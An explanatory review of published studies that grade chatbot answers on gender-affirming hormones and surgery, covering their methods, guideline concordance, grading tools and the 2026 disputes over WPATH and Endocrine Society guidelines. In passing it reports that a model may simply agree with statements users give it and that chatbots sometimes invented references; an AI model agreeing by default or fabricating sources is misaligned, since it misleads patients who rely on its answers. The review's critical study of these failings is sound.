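# Clinical-journal evaluations of ChatGPT answers on gender-affirming hormones and surgery

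## What the studies test and where they come from

Since 2023, clinicians have asked ChatGPT and other chatbots patients' questions about gender-affirming hormones and surgery, graded the answers, and published the results, mostly in plastic-surgery journals. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write a new reply to each question. The clinicians expect patients to read such replies before an appointment or instead of one. They want to know whether the answers are correct, whether they leave out anything important, and whether an ordinary reader could follow them.

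### The treatments

Gender dysphoria is the distress some people feel because their body, or the sex on their birth record, does not match their sense of their own gender. Gender incongruence is the mismatch itself, with or without distress. Gender-affirming hormone therapy uses oestrogen (often with a drug that blocks testosterone) for people who want a more typically female body, and testosterone for people who want a more typically male one. According to Wilkes (2018), in *Gender-Dysphoric/Gender-Incongruent Persons*, the regimen should suppress the sex hormones the patient's body makes and keep hormone levels in the normal range for the affirmed gender. Some of the changes are hard to undo, and some patients run higher risks than others. *An introduction to gender affirming healthcare*, an article for family doctors, therefore lists conditions a clinician should look for before prescribing,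 including liver, kidney and heart disease, high blood pressure, blood clots, cancer and diabetes.

Top surgery is chest surgery. For transmasculine patients, who were recorded as female at birth, the surgeon removes breast tissue and reshapes the chest, an operation called gender-affirming mastectomy. For transfeminine patients, who were recorded as male at birth, the usual operation is breast augmentation.

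Vaginoplasty creates a vagina, most often from the skin of the penis and scrotum. Phalloplasty creates a penis using a flap of tissue from another part of the body, such as the forearm, thigh, back or abdomen. Metoidioplasty creates a smaller penis from the clitoris, which testosterone has already enlarged, by releasing and rearranging the tissue around it. Facial feminization is a group of operations on the bone and soft tissue of the face, including the brow, nose and jaw.

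The studies use the term "gender-affirming", which reflects a particular view of gender identity. *Exploring the gender care experiences and perspectives of individuals*, a Canadian study of people who stopped or reversed a transition, traces the affirmative model of care to the idea that no gender identity is a disorder. Some critics of the treatments avoid the term or distance themselves from it. The Advocate, an American LGBTQ magazine, quoted a post in which the campaign group Gays Against Groomers put "gender affirming care" for minors in quotation marks.

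### The two guidelines

In most of these studies, graders mark ChatGPT's answers using a general checklist, a rating scale or their own judgement, but in a few they check the answers against one or both of two clinical guidelines.

The World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), an international association of clinicians and researchers, publishes the *Standards of Care*. Version 8, published in 2022, is a book-length document that gives recommendations on assessment, hormones, surgery and other care, with the reasoning for each. Version 7 recommended one professional assessment before an adult started hormones or had chest surgery, and two before genital surgery. These recommendations can change between editions, so a study has to name the edition it uses.

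The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, published its guideline in 2017, replacing one from 2009. The guideline is narrower and focuses more on drugs and monitoring. As Wilkes summarises it, clinicians should check patients every three months in the first year of treatment and once or twice a year after that. They should measure hormone levels, watch cardiovascular risk, and periodically test prolactin, a pituitary hormone, in transgender women who take oestrogen. They should also tell every patient about ways to preserve fertility. The guideline recommends against hormone treatment before puberty. For adolescents who meet its criteria, it recommends first suppressing puberty with drugs, then giving oestrogen or testosterone, usually by about 16. Genital surgery normally comes after at least a year of consistent hormone treatment.

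A patient could ask a chatbot about any of these points, and a grader could check the reply line by line. But both guidelines have critics, and a reply can match a guideline without being true.

### How a typical study runs

These studies start with a list of questions or search phrases. In *The utility of ChatGPT in gender-affirming mastectomy education*, Snee, Lava and colleagues (2024) took ten questions from online forums and physicians' websites, covering the time before and after the operation. In *Assesing the proficiency and alignment of ChatGPT 3.5 responses with guidelines*, Tekin, Ertürk and colleagues (2024), a team of endocrinologists in Ankara, used twenty questions based partly on the guidelines and partly on what patients often ask. Three were on terms, four on hormone therapy, four on side effects and long-term care, two on surgery and seven on other matters. In *A multimetric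 health literacy analysis of phalloplasty techniques*, Raquepo, Tobin and colleagues (2025) entered the same search phrases, rather than full questions, into Google and three chatbots.

Next, someone enters the questions into the chatbot and saves the replies. For *Assessing the Quality of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Generated Patient Education* (Campos, Almeflehi and colleagues, 2026), the lead author opened a new ChatGPT account, to imitate a person searching for the first time, and entered 18 prompts about top surgery one by one. The prompts were based on mEQIP (modified Ensuring Quality Information for Patients), a 36-item checklist with 18 items on content, 6 on identification (who wrote the text, when, and from what sources) and 12 on structure. Campos and colleagues reworded the 18 content items as prompts, and their raters then scored the replies on the full checklist, so half of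 the scoring items had also been used as prompts.

Studies usually save one answer per question, but a chatbot can answer the same question differently on another try. Whiles and Terry (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, a review of chatbot research in urology, describe a study that put each question to ChatGPT 3.5 in three separate conversations. In a quarter of the question sets, the three replies did not all get the same rating for appropriateness. Hassanzadeh, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Facial Feminization Surgery*, partly addressed this problem by putting their nine questions to ChatGPT and Google's Bard twice, three months apart. Over that long a gap, though, a change in the answers could come from ordinary variation or from an update to the model.

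Graders, usually clinicians, then score the text, mostly for accuracy and completeness (whether it contains what a patient needs). Snee and colleagues also scored danger. Tekin and colleagues sorted each reply into one of four classes, from compatible with the guidelines to incompatible. Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a modified form of DISCERN, a questionnaire for rating written information about treatment choices. Campos and colleagues gave an item one point if the answer was correct and complete. They gave it zero if the item did not apply or if the answer was wrong, incomplete or contradictory, so leaving out a complication scored the same as inventing one.

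As Whiles and Terry pointed out in January 2024, nobody had validated an instrument for judging chatbot answers to medical questions, so research teams wrote their own scales or borrowed tools from other uses. The results are hard to combine because there is no way to convert a mark out of 36 into a four-class guideline rating.

The last measurement, readability, requires no medical knowledge. A formula uses the length of sentences and words to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. Software calculates the score in seconds, and factual errors in the text don't affect it. Yi, Scialdone and colleagues (2025) based their study, *Comparing Large Language Models as Health Literacy Tools*, on this measurement. They searched Google for 15 terms related to gender-affirming surgery, took the first 20 text results, asked eight models to simplify them, and ran the new versions through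 a readability calculator.

Publication takes much longer than any of this, and the models change in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the paper by Campos and colleagues, which tested ChatGPT-4, came out in April 2026. Google had already retired the name Bard by the time Hassanzadeh and colleagues published.

### The first papers, in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and doctors took it up quickly. In an April 2023 survey of 456 urologists, cited by Whiles and Terry, nearly 20% said they used it in clinical practice, mainly for patient education. Plastic surgeons were also quick to write about it. In March 2023 the *Aesthetic Surgery Journal* published *Expanding Cosmetic Plastic Surgery Research Using ChatGPT*, which describes asking the chatbot for 20 new ideas for systematic reviews.

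A month later the same journal published *Ask and You Shall Receive*, an editorial on gender-affirmation surgery that Najafali, Camacho and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write. It covers the use of chatbots in this field and "strategies to increase widespread adoption". The editorial is more useful as history than as evidence. It can show that ChatGPT writes passable journal prose, but it doesn't test the quality of its answers to patients, and a chatbot's argument for wider use of chatbots is not independent evidence.

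Researchers had already begun grading ChatGPT's answers by then. Grippaudo and colleagues in Rome collected their data in February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release. They asked it about phalloplasty and top surgery as a patient might, and had 15 plastic-surgery residents and 15 people from outside health care rate the answers on EQIP.

That checklist's developers published it in 2004 for written health information in general, and surgeons later used it to grade websites. Much of the chatbot literature grew out of that practice. Fotouhi, Chiang and colleagues (2023) were still studying patients' most common searches and the online material available to them in *What do patients want to know about gender-affirming surgery?*. Hirpara, Amin and colleagues (2024) scored 93 websites on the checklist's 36 items in *Does the Internet Provide Quality Information on Metoidioplasty?*,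 then scored ChatGPT as another source.

### The studies found

The table lists eight studies that ran text through a chatbot and scored the output. A dash means the study's abstract does not give that detail.

| Study | Year | Journal | Model | Questions | Graders | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grippaudo and colleagues | Data from 2023 | *Plastic Reconstructive & Regenerative Surgery* | ChatGPT, version — | — | 30 (15 residents, 15 lay people) | Phalloplasty, top surgery |
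| Tekin and colleagues | 2024 | *Endocrine Abstracts* (congress poster) | ChatGPT 3.5 | 20 | — | Hormones, surgery and general questions |
| Hirpara and colleagues | 2024 | *Annals of Plastic Surgery* | ChatGPT, version — | — | — | Metoidioplasty |
| Snee and colleagues | 2024 | *Journal of Plastic, Reconstructive & Aesthetic Surgery* | ChatGPT, version — | 10 | Physicians, number — | Mastectomy |
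| Raquepo and colleagues | 2025 | *Journal of Plastic, Reconstructive & Aesthetic Surgery* | ChatGPT-4o mini, Gemini, Meta AI | Search phrases for 4 donor sites | — | Phalloplasty |
| Yi and colleagues | 2025 | *Journal of Health Communication* | 8 models, including ChatGPT 4, Gemini and Claude | None; web texts from 15 search terms | None; readability calculator | Gender-affirming surgery in general |
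| Hassanzadeh and colleagues | 2025 | *Facial Plastic Surgery & Aesthetic Medicine* | ChatGPT (version —), Bard | 9, asked twice | 5 | Facial feminization |
| Campos and colleagues | 2026 | *Cureus* | ChatGPT-4 | 18 | 4 | Top surgery, both kinds |

This list is probably incomplete. Campos and colleagues cite another study of frequently asked questions, by Rothchild, Jung and Ricci, in the *Journal of Homosexuality* in 2026. Researchers have also studied people's own use of chatbots. *Exploring the role of ChatGPT in decision making for gender-affirming surgery* (2025) surveyed people who were considering surgery.

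Five of the eight studies appeared in plastic-surgery journals, and the *Cureus* paper came from a plastic-surgery department. A search for full papers in endocrinology and urology journals found none. The one endocrinology entry is a poster that Tekin and colleagues presented at the European Congress of Endocrinology in Stockholm in May 2024, and only its one-page abstract is available. That leaves four questions in the table dedicated to hormone therapy, which endocrinologists manage, or eight counting those on side effects and long-term care.

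The gap in urology is more surprising, since urologists treat many of the complications of genital surgery and began testing chatbots early. At the start of 2024, Whiles and Terry listed seven urology studies of chatbots, on subjects such as cancer and kidney stones, but none on gender-affirming care. A later study, *Assessing ChatGPT responses to frequently asked patient questions in reconstructive urology*, tested ChatGPT-4o on 125 questions in six areas, but incontinence is the only area named in its summary.

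Journals have also evaluated what chatbots tell patients about hormones. A urology journal published *Responses of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots to Testosterone Replacement Therapy* (2025). The journal *Menopause* published *Evaluation of the accuracy and readability of large language model responses* (2025), in which four blinded experts rated replies to 35 questions on menopause and hormone therapy. Transgender patients take oestrogen and testosterone too, but for other purposes and often alongside drugs that suppress their own hormones, so the grades from those two studies do not apply to chatbot answers for transgender patients.

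## Answers checked against clinical guidelines

Three studies compared chatbot replies with the WPATH Standards of Care 8, and one of them also used the Endocrine Society guideline. With a guideline, graders have a fixed text to mark against, and readers can check the marks against the same text. This only helps if the questions are ones a chatbot could get wrong and the guideline is good enough to serve as an answer key.

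### Ninety-five statements and no disagreements

Several people behind the ChatGPT-written editorial of April 2023 also ran the largest of these studies. In *Artificial intelligence knowledge of evidence-based recommendations in gender affirmation surgery*, Najafali, Hinson and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 95 recommendation statements from WPATH's Standards of Care 8 and recorded whether each reply agreed. Seventy replies agreed (74%), 25 were neutral (26%) and none disagreed. Twelve (13%) mentioned WPATH directly. The paper cites OpenAI's website as of 24 April 2023, so the model was probably GPT-3.5 or an early GPT-4. Two of the researchers, the surgeons Loren Schechter and Shane Morrison, had helped to write the Standards of Care 8 and are listed in WPATH's *SOC8 Contributors* (2021).

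The prompt in this study already contained the answer, whereas a patient who asks how many assessments she needs before an operation relies on the chatbot to supply the number. A model could have agreed with most of the statements without any information about the guideline, either because professional recommendations usually sound sensible or because the model tends to agree with its users. The total of seventy agreements therefore doesn't show whether they came from knowledge of the guideline, from that tendency or from both.

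Reversed statements would show whether the model can tell WPATH's position from its opposite or simply says yes. The researchers could rewrite each recommendation to contradict WPATH, enter the original and the reversal in separate new conversations, and compare the rates of agreement. The larger the drop in agreement from the originals to the reversals, the better the model distinguishes the two positions. Najafali and colleagues measured a rate of 0.74 for the originals. If the rate for the reversals were also 0.74, the model would simply be saying yes. If it were zero, the model would be telling the two positions apart in about three cases out of four.

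The reversed statements would have to be plausible. A model can reject "never discuss fertility with a patient" because of its tone alone, so it would be better to change a detail, such as the length of a waiting period. Recommendations from version 7 that WPATH later changed would work well because specialists once endorsed them, and a model that agrees with both editions is not distinguishing current guidance from outdated guidance. A more direct test would turn each statement into an open question and mark the reply against the original.

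Najafali and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may be a viable tool for educating patients about surgery. The 95 statements provide little support for this, because patients rarely bring a chatbot correct recommendations to approve. Some do ask it to confirm something they have read, but that information may be wrong, and the study did not test how ChatGPT responds to incorrect statements.

### Questions on hormones, stroke and seizure

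Tekin and colleagues, endocrinologists in Ankara, put 20 questions to ChatGPT 3.5. They classed 11 replies (55%) as compatible with the two guidelines, nine (45%) as compatible but insufficient, and none in either of the incompatible classes. These 20 replies are better evidence of knowledge than the 70 agreements because the chatbot had to produce the content itself.

Most of the insufficient replies were about hormones. Three of the four replies on hormone therapy were insufficient, as were three of the four on adverse outcomes and long-term care. Only three of the other 12 replies, on definitions, surgery and miscellaneous matters, were insufficient. With numbers this small, chance could account for some of the gap. If the nine insufficient replies had fallen at random among the 20 questions, six or more would have landed in those two categories about 4% of the time. That figure understates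 the role of chance, because the two categories were grouped together after looking at the results.

The pattern is still plausible, because hormone treatment needs so much screening and monitoring that a short reply can leave out a lot. For example, a reply might correctly say that oestrogen can cause blood clots but omit that a patient's medical history affects her risk, which she needs to know.

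On three questions, ChatGPT gave information that the guidelines do not contain, including details of specialised surgical centres and insurance. It also went into more detail about facial hair, which transgender men often ask about. Tekin and colleagues say they could not confirm where this material came from or whether it was correct. Their scale has no category for such additions. A grader who followed it strictly could have rated a reply compatible even if ChatGPT had invented a clinic, because the reply would not have contradicted either guideline.

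Some of the same experts worked on both guidelines, so agreement with both does not amount to two separate confirmations. According to WPATH, Vin Tangpricha led the hormone chapter of the Standards of Care 8 and served on the Endocrine Society's guideline committee, and another contributor, Joshua Safer, co-wrote the Endocrine Society's 2017 guideline.

In a 2025 neurology conference abstract, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Uncover Stroke and Seizure Risk*, Williamson, Hirani and Etienne asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google Gemini and Meta AI how gender-affirming hormones affect the risk of stroke and seizure. They compared the replies with the Standards of Care 8 and, where WPATH offered no guidance, with what they judged to be the best published papers. Most replies reflected the uncertainty and lack of consensus in the field, and all four chatbots advised seeing a healthcare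 provider. The replies varied a lot in length, and none of the chatbots cited academic sources consistently.

The abstract gives no scores, so the four models can't be ranked from it. The study's method is still useful because when research has not settled a question, the correct answer is that nobody knows yet, and the answer key must count that as correct. However, the researchers chose the papers themselves, and a different team could pick other studies and give the same reply a lower score.

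### How WPATH wrote its recommendations

According to WPATH's *Methodology for the Development of SOC8*, members of each chapter drafted recommendation statements. A separate team carried out systematic reviews, which are structured searches and assessments of all the relevant studies, for the statements thought to need one. Every member of the project then scored every statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). A statement passed if at least 75% of them gave it 7 or more. Statements that failed were rewritten, and WPATH dropped any that failed three rounds.

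Chapter members graded the strength of a statement only after it had passed, considering both research and clinical experience. "We recommend" marks a strong recommendation, and "we suggest" marks a weaker one, where the evidence has gaps or patients are likely to want different things. The plan was to print a rating of the evidence's certainty only beside statements that drew on a systematic review.

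The Standards of Care 8 include some recommendations based on a formal review and others based mainly on consensus among specialists. A score of 70 out of 95 gives them equal weight. Where WPATH only suggests something, a neutral reply may be more accurate than a firm yes, but it lowers the rate of agreement.

### Criticism of the guidelines

Several groups have assessed these guidelines with AGREE II, a standard questionnaire on how a guideline's developers worked. It covers matters such as how they searched for evidence and handled conflicts of interest, but not whether their recommendations are right.

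Dahlen, Connolly and colleagues published a systematic review of international guidelines on transgender health in *BMJ Open* in 2021. They found that guidelines on transition tended to lack rigour and rely on weaker research. The review predates version 8 of the WPATH guidelines, so its findings on WPATH apply to version 7. In November 2022 three of the review's authors published a response to version 8, arguing that outdated methods had made its content less trustworthy. The reading list for *Gender Dysphoria Treatment Guidelines*, a course for clinicians, includes that response and an October 2022 article in which Eckert and McLamore defended version 8.

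*Quality of the World Professional Association for Transgender Health Guideline* (Zhang, Januś and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest appraisal of version 8. Six clinicians and two guideline methodologists scored the chapters on adolescents, children, hormone therapy, mental health, primary care and surgery. Rigour of development scored 39% to 47%, depending on the chapter. Editorial independence, which covers funding and competing interests, scored 43% to 44%, and applicability, meaning how far a guideline helps clinicians put its advice into practice, scored 28% to 40%. A score of 0% means that every assessor gave every item the lowest mark of 1, and 100% means that they all gave 7, so the rigour scores correspond to average marks of about 3.3 to 3.8.

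Two of the eight assessors recommended using the chapters, three recommended using them with changes, and three advised against using them. The appraisal matters for adult care because it includes the hormone and surgery chapters, which apply to adults as well as adolescents. The Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine, an organisation sceptical of medical transition for young people, funded the appraisal. *WPATH's Guidelines Don't Meet Basic Medical Standards*, an LGB Courage Coalition advocacy post that welcomes the findings, reports this funding and says the funder had no role in collecting, analysing or reporting the data.

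Two government-commissioned reviews deal only with children and adolescents. The paediatrician Hilary Cass completed the Cass Review for NHS England in 2024. For that review, researchers at the University of York appraised guidelines for this age group and rated most poorly for rigour, including WPATH's and the Endocrine Society's. Cass also observed that the guidelines had drawn on one another, which made the consensus look broader than the evidence behind it. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a review in 2025. Metro Weekly's *Plastic Surgeons Walk Back Support for Trans Youth Surgery* (2026) reports that the HHS review rejected hormones and surgery for minors and recommended psychotherapy, and that critics called it politically driven and said its conclusion was fixed in advance. Other medical experts have criticised the methods of both reviews, according to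 Axios' *Plastic surgeons urge against surgeries for trans youths* (2026).

### The defence

The Endocrine Society (2026) answered its critics in a February letter to the US Medicaid agency, which had proposed to stop federal funding of these treatments for patients under 18. It based its argument on GRADE, a widely used system for rating the quality of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. GRADE starts randomised trials at "high" and observational studies at "low" or "very low". A randomised trial would assign treatment by chance rather than by need, which the society says raises ethical concerns. The strength of a recommendation also depends on patients' values and preferences, so GRADE allows a panel to make a strong recommendation on low-quality evidence.

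The letter adds that the 2017 guideline cites more than 260 studies and that more than 20 medical societies support it. It also says that the Cass Review presented no new research contradicting the guideline and accepted that transition is the best outcome for some young people.

The hardest disagreement is about values. The 2017 guideline suggests puberty-delaying drugs for adolescents, and states that this suggestion places a high value on avoiding unwanted physical changes and a lower value on avoiding possible harm from early suppression. The American Society of Plastic Surgeons' *Position Statement on Gender Surgery for Children and Adolescents* (2026) objects that there is no good research on whether fully informed patients and their carers would weigh the two that way. It also argues that a patient's right to choose among appropriate treatments does not oblige a surgeon to offer one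 whose benefits do not clearly outweigh its risks. More research could settle some questions, such as what patients want, but not how much weight an adolescent's wishes should carry when the evidence is poor.

### Where the organisations stood in 2026

Many of the chatbot studies appeared in plastic-surgery journals, so the plastic surgeons' position is relevant here. In February 2026 the American Society of Plastic Surgeons advised members to delay chest, genital and facial surgery until a patient is at least 19. It said the statement was not a clinical guideline, and that as of August 2024 it had not endorsed any outside guideline for minors. Metro Weekly reports that in 2019 the society opposed state restrictions on such care for minors. Some members were unhappy with the change. Transgender Map's *American Society of Plastic Surgeons*, a page on an advocacy site, reproduces an open letter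 of 9 February from the society's Gender Surgery Task Force and reports that the board had not consulted the task force. The new advice covers 18-year-olds, who are legal adults in most US states, but does not address surgery for patients 19 and over.

In June 2026 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, sued WPATH together with Alaska, Iowa, Nebraska and Texas. They allege that WPATH made false or unsupported claims about treatments for minors and removed its age limits for surgery in 2022 without medical evidence. They also accuse WPATH of ignoring the results of its own evidence reviews, according to Axios' *FTC sues medical group over trans care statements* (2026). The case was still open on 20 July, when the plaintiffs filed the FTC's *Notice of Filing of Partially-Unredacted Complaint* (2026).

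WPATH (2026) called the suit baseless and said that the agency had no jurisdiction over it or its noncommercial speech. It said that a federal judge had earlier found it in a strong position to prove that the agency was acting in retaliation. It also said that it bases its guidelines on established scientific standards, expert consensus and patients' values. This general description of its process does not answer the specific charge about the evidence reviews.

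The Endocrine Society stands by its 2017 guideline but is revising it, which it describes as a routine update with new systematic reviews. *Major medical society re-examines clinical guidelines for gender-affirming care*, a February 2024 CNN report by Christensen, gave the expected time as about three years, which points to 2027. A reply that Tekin and colleagues classed as compatible in 2024 could then become incompatible.

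In 2026 HHS also wrote to the Endocrine Society, the American Medical Association and others to ask for their current positions on care for minors and any planned revisions. They had ten business days to reply, according to Truthout's *HHS Demands Answers From Medical Orgs Over Support for Youth Gender-Affirming Care*. The Manhattan Institute's *HHS Issues New Demands to Major Medical Associations and More*, written by a critic of these treatments for minors, lists WPATH as another recipient. It counts only two American medical groups that have broken with the guidelines, the plastic surgeons and the American College of Pediatricians, a small conservative organisation. The Pediatric Endocrine Society's *PES Statement Supporting Access to Gender Care* says the benefits of medical treatment outweigh the risks for many young people when clinicians select patients appropriately.

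### Reading a concordance score

Readers who accept the two guidelines can take the Ankara result as moderately good news about an old model. None of ChatGPT 3.5's 20 replies contradicted either guideline, and 11 were adequate on their own. The other nine, mostly about hormones, needed more information from a clinician or a better source. Even a "compatible" reply isn't necessarily true, since a guideline can fall behind the research and doesn't cover which clinics are open or what an insurer will pay for.

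A reader who rejects the guidelines can accept all of the study's marks but take them to show only that ChatGPT repeats the position of WPATH and the Endocrine Society fairly faithfully. On this view, where that position is mistaken, a high score means that the mistake reaches more patients. A doctor who holds this view can still use the score as a guide to what patients may have read before they come in.

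If a 17-year-old asks a chatbot whether she is old enough for top surgery, a reply that sets no minimum age and stresses individual assessment would be close to version 8 but would conflict with the plastic surgeons' advice to wait until 19. A grader could mark it right or wrong depending on which document they used, and the best reply would probably tell her that the organisations disagree. An adult might instead ask how often to have check-ups in the first year on hormones. The Endocrine Society recommends every three months, and none of the criticism described above disputes that.

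Many people accept the guidelines for adults but doubt them for adolescents. The published totals are of little use to these people because the 74% from Najafali and colleagues and the 55% from Ankara don't separate the two age groups. Graders could easily fix this by reporting results for each group and by grading factual claims, such as whether a change is reversible, separately from recommendations about who should have treatment.

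## Answers scored by panels of clinicians

Guidelines leave out much of what patients ask, such as how soon they can lift a suitcase after chest surgery. For questions like that, research teams usually have clinicians read ChatGPT's reply and score it from their own knowledge. A panel can grade anything this way, including tone. But there is no written answer key, so a reader who doubts a score has nothing to check it against.

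### How an opinion becomes a number

The simplest tool is a rating scale. A surgeon reads a reply about recovery and gives it, say, 8 out of 10 for accuracy. The other graders do the same, and the researchers average the scores. Graders can mean different things by the same score. One surgeon might take off a point for each mistake, while another might give an 8 to a reply with no mistakes but little detail. Some teams try to prevent this by having graders agree beforehand on how to use the scale. Işıktekin, Kırış and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Breast Augmentation*, did this with ten surgeons, who then used a quality scale to score replies to 12 questions without knowing which chatbot had written each reply.

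DISCERN is a set of 16 questions that a team based in Oxford developed in the 1990s to help patients judge leaflets, books and articles. The first eight ask whether the text is trustworthy, for instance whether it states its aims, makes its sources clear and is balanced. The next seven deal with the treatments, including their risks and what happens without them, and the last asks for an overall rating. Each question gets a mark from 1 to 5, so totals run from 16 to 80, the range Fotouhi and colleagues used when they graded websites. A total of 40 is only 37.5% of the way up that range, because the lowest possible score is 16.

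Charnock (1998), in *The DISCERN Handbook*, warns that DISCERN cannot establish whether the evidence behind a text is accurate, because that would require checking other sources. A leaflet that gives a wrong dose could therefore score well if its aims are clear and its references are dated.

The tool is also not well suited to chatbot answers. Its first question is whether the text opens by stating what it covers and who it is for. Leaflets often do, but a direct answer to "Will I lose feeling in my nipples?" usually doesn't, so a chatbot can lose marks for answering directly. Raters who give the lowest mark on this question should skip the second, which is whether the text achieves its aims.

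Answers can score well on average even if a few are dangerous, whichever tool a panel uses. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, a 2026 review, summarises a study of ChatGPT's answers about spinal surgery. In that study, 97% of the surgeons rated the answers very understandable and 86% considered them satisfactory, but 31% of the answers were too general and 1.3% contained serious medical errors.

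An error rate of 1.3% is about one answer in 77. If errors occur at random, a panel that grades ten answers has an 88% chance of seeing no serious errors, and it would have to grade about 230 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But errors may not occur at random. In a study of thoracic surgery from the same review, 92% of ChatGPT's responses were appropriate and comprehensive, and the inadequate ones were concentrated among answers about surgical complications and the diagnosis of symptoms, where a bad answer could do the most harm.

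### Ten questions about mastectomy

In the mastectomy study by Snee and colleagues, physicians gave ChatGPT's ten answers mean scores of 8.8 for accuracy, 7.8 for comprehensiveness and 2.2 for danger, where lower is better.

The abstract doesn't state the range of the scale. A mean of 8.8 rules out a five-point or seven-point scale, and the top mark is most likely 10. The bottom mark also matters, especially for danger, because a score of 2.2 is 22% of the way up a scale from 0 to 10 but only 13% of the way up a scale from 1 to 10.

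*Preoperative Patient Guidance and Education in Aesthetic Breast Plastic Surgery*, a 2024 study of ChatGPT, reports scores of 7.1 for accuracy and 7.0 for comprehensiveness, out of a stated maximum of 10, on breast augmentation, lifts and reductions. The two studies used different questions and different graders, so their scores don't show that ChatGPT knows more about gender-affirming mastectomy than about those operations.

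Snee and colleagues also report spreads around the mean scores of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.7 for comprehensiveness and 0.4 for danger. It is unclear from the abstract whether these measure differences between questions or between graders. If they are standard deviations across the ten questions, no reply's score can be more than 9/√10, or about 2.85, standard deviations from the mean. For danger that is 1.1 points, so no reply averaged more than about 3.3.

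Each reply's score is an average over graders, so a reply can score within the limit even if one physician gave it the worst possible mark. For example, if four graders gave a reply 1, 1, 1 and 10 for danger, its average would be 3.25.

The physicians' written comments are more informative than their scores. The physicians liked ChatGPT's tone, its respect for patients' autonomy and its advice to seek professional medical and mental health care. They also found generic information, misinformation, support for debated techniques, and passages that treated gender dysphoria as a pathology. A separate problem is that the replies were written at a university reading level.

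The misinformation is hard to reconcile with an accuracy score of 8.8. The abstract doesn't describe the errors or give the number of replies affected. A patient would need to know whether the misinformation was, for example, a minor detail about scars or a wrong instruction about medication.

An answer can be accurate but generic. Surgeons choose a mastectomy technique partly by breast size and skin quality, and without this information a chatbot can only list the options. In the 2024 breast-surgery study, the researchers told ChatGPT to ask any questions it needed to understand the patient, and it asked none. A panel that scores answers one at a time for accuracy would miss this problem.

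When surgeons disagree about a technique, a reply that recommends it will look right to some graders and wrong to others. If half of a panel gives the reply 10 and the other half gives it 6, the mean is 8, the same as if every grader had given it 8. Publishing the individual marks would let readers see the split.

The complaint about pathology is partly about values. The American Psychiatric Association includes gender dysphoria in its manual of mental disorders, so a reply that calls it a psychiatric diagnosis is accurate. The World Health Organization has moved gender incongruence out of the mental-disorders chapter of its classification, and many clinicians and patients find the language of disorder stigmatising. Others think the language is appropriate and would not mark a reply down for it. A separate score for wording would let each reader decide how much wording should count. Standard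 checklists don't provide one. Campos and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that mEQIP does not capture cultural sensitivity or inclusivity.

The paper led to some discussion in the journal. Snee, Lava and colleagues published a two-page letter, *ChatGPT and mastectomy education* (2025), in the next volume. Authors who write a letter about their own paper are usually replying to a reader, but the catalogue entry has no abstract, critic's name or description of the dispute.

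### Why Bard's answers improved

Hassanzadeh and colleagues collected answers about facial feminization from ChatGPT and Bard in two rounds, three months apart, and had five blinded expert reviewers rate them using the modified DISCERN. In the first round, ChatGPT scored higher on harmlessness, truthfulness, relevance, bias, sources and aims. In the second, Bard often matched it. The abstract gives no scores, model versions or dates for the two rounds, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

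Two of those criteria, harmlessness and truthfulness, are not in the original DISCERN. They make the tool more useful for evaluating chatbots, because the original cannot measure whether an answer is harmful or true. But the Oxford team tested agreement between raters only on the original questions.

ChatGPT's early lead on sources also calls for some caution. The original DISCERN question is whether it is clear where the information came from, and a rater can answer yes without looking anything up. Chatbots of that period sometimes invented references. *Assessing the Informational Value of Large Language Models Responses in Aesthetic Surgery*, which compared the same two products, reports that neither could provide the sources for its responses.

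Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that "repeated exposure seems to improve the quality of responses over time", which suggests that the chatbots improved because they had been asked the questions before. That is unlikely, because a chatbot's model doesn't change each time a user asks a question. A company may use saved conversations to train a later version, but nine questions would be a tiny part of that material, and the company could not tell from the questions alone which answers were right.

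The results also count against the exposure theory. Both chatbots received the same nine questions, yet Bard gained on ChatGPT. Exposure could explain this only if Bard learned faster from the questions or ChatGPT had little room to improve.

An update to the product is a simpler explanation. Google changed the model behind Bard in May and December 2023. Without dates for the two rounds, it is unclear whether either change fell between them, but Google also made smaller changes throughout the year. Bard could also improve without a new model. According to *Assessing the Informational Value of Large Language Models Responses in Aesthetic Surgery*, Bard drew on Google search, while ChatGPT 3.5 relied on data last updated in January 2022. If a hospital put up a better page about facial feminization between the two rounds, Bard might have used it.

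Chance could also account for some of the change. In each round, five reviewers rated each chatbot's answers to nine questions, so the 45 ratings per chatbot cover only nine replies. If two of Bard's first-round replies happened to be poor, ordinary replies in the second round would look like an improvement.

Researchers could separate the effects of exposure and updates with fairly little extra work. In the second round, they could add nine new questions of similar difficulty that nobody on the team had asked before. To measure improvement on these, they would need first-round scores, which a second team could collect using a separate account and only a few questions each. A still cleaner test would use a fixed version of a model, which some companies offer to software developers. If its answers to the old questions stayed the same after three months while the public product's answers improved,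 the update would be responsible.

Patients could get better advice by repeating a question if exposure improved the answers. But if Google's updates improved them, asking again would only produce another version, and a later update could make the answers worse.

The ranking of ChatGPT and Bard also varied by subject. In *Assessing the Informational Value of Large Language Models Responses in Aesthetic Surgery*, plastic surgeons preferred ChatGPT's answers on eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin but Bard's on dermal fillers. A result for facial feminization therefore may not hold for phalloplasty or hormones.

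### Heart risks and frequently asked questions

Most panels have graded answers about surgery, but Deb, Fradley and colleagues (2025) studied answers about the heart and blood vessels in *Evaluation of Information About Cardiovascular Implications of Gender-Affirming Care*. They reasoned that restrictive laws in several US states might push patients towards chatbots. A team of cardiologists who describe themselves as LGBTQ-affirming used validated tools for assessing patient-education material to rate replies from GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Bing.

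GPT-4, Gemini and Bing all stressed that patients need care from several specialties. Their answers differed in comprehensiveness, cultural appropriateness and presentation. GPT-4 and Gemini did better than Bing, particularly at giving balanced and culturally sensitive information. The abstract doesn't give the scores or the number of questions, so it's unclear how much better they did.

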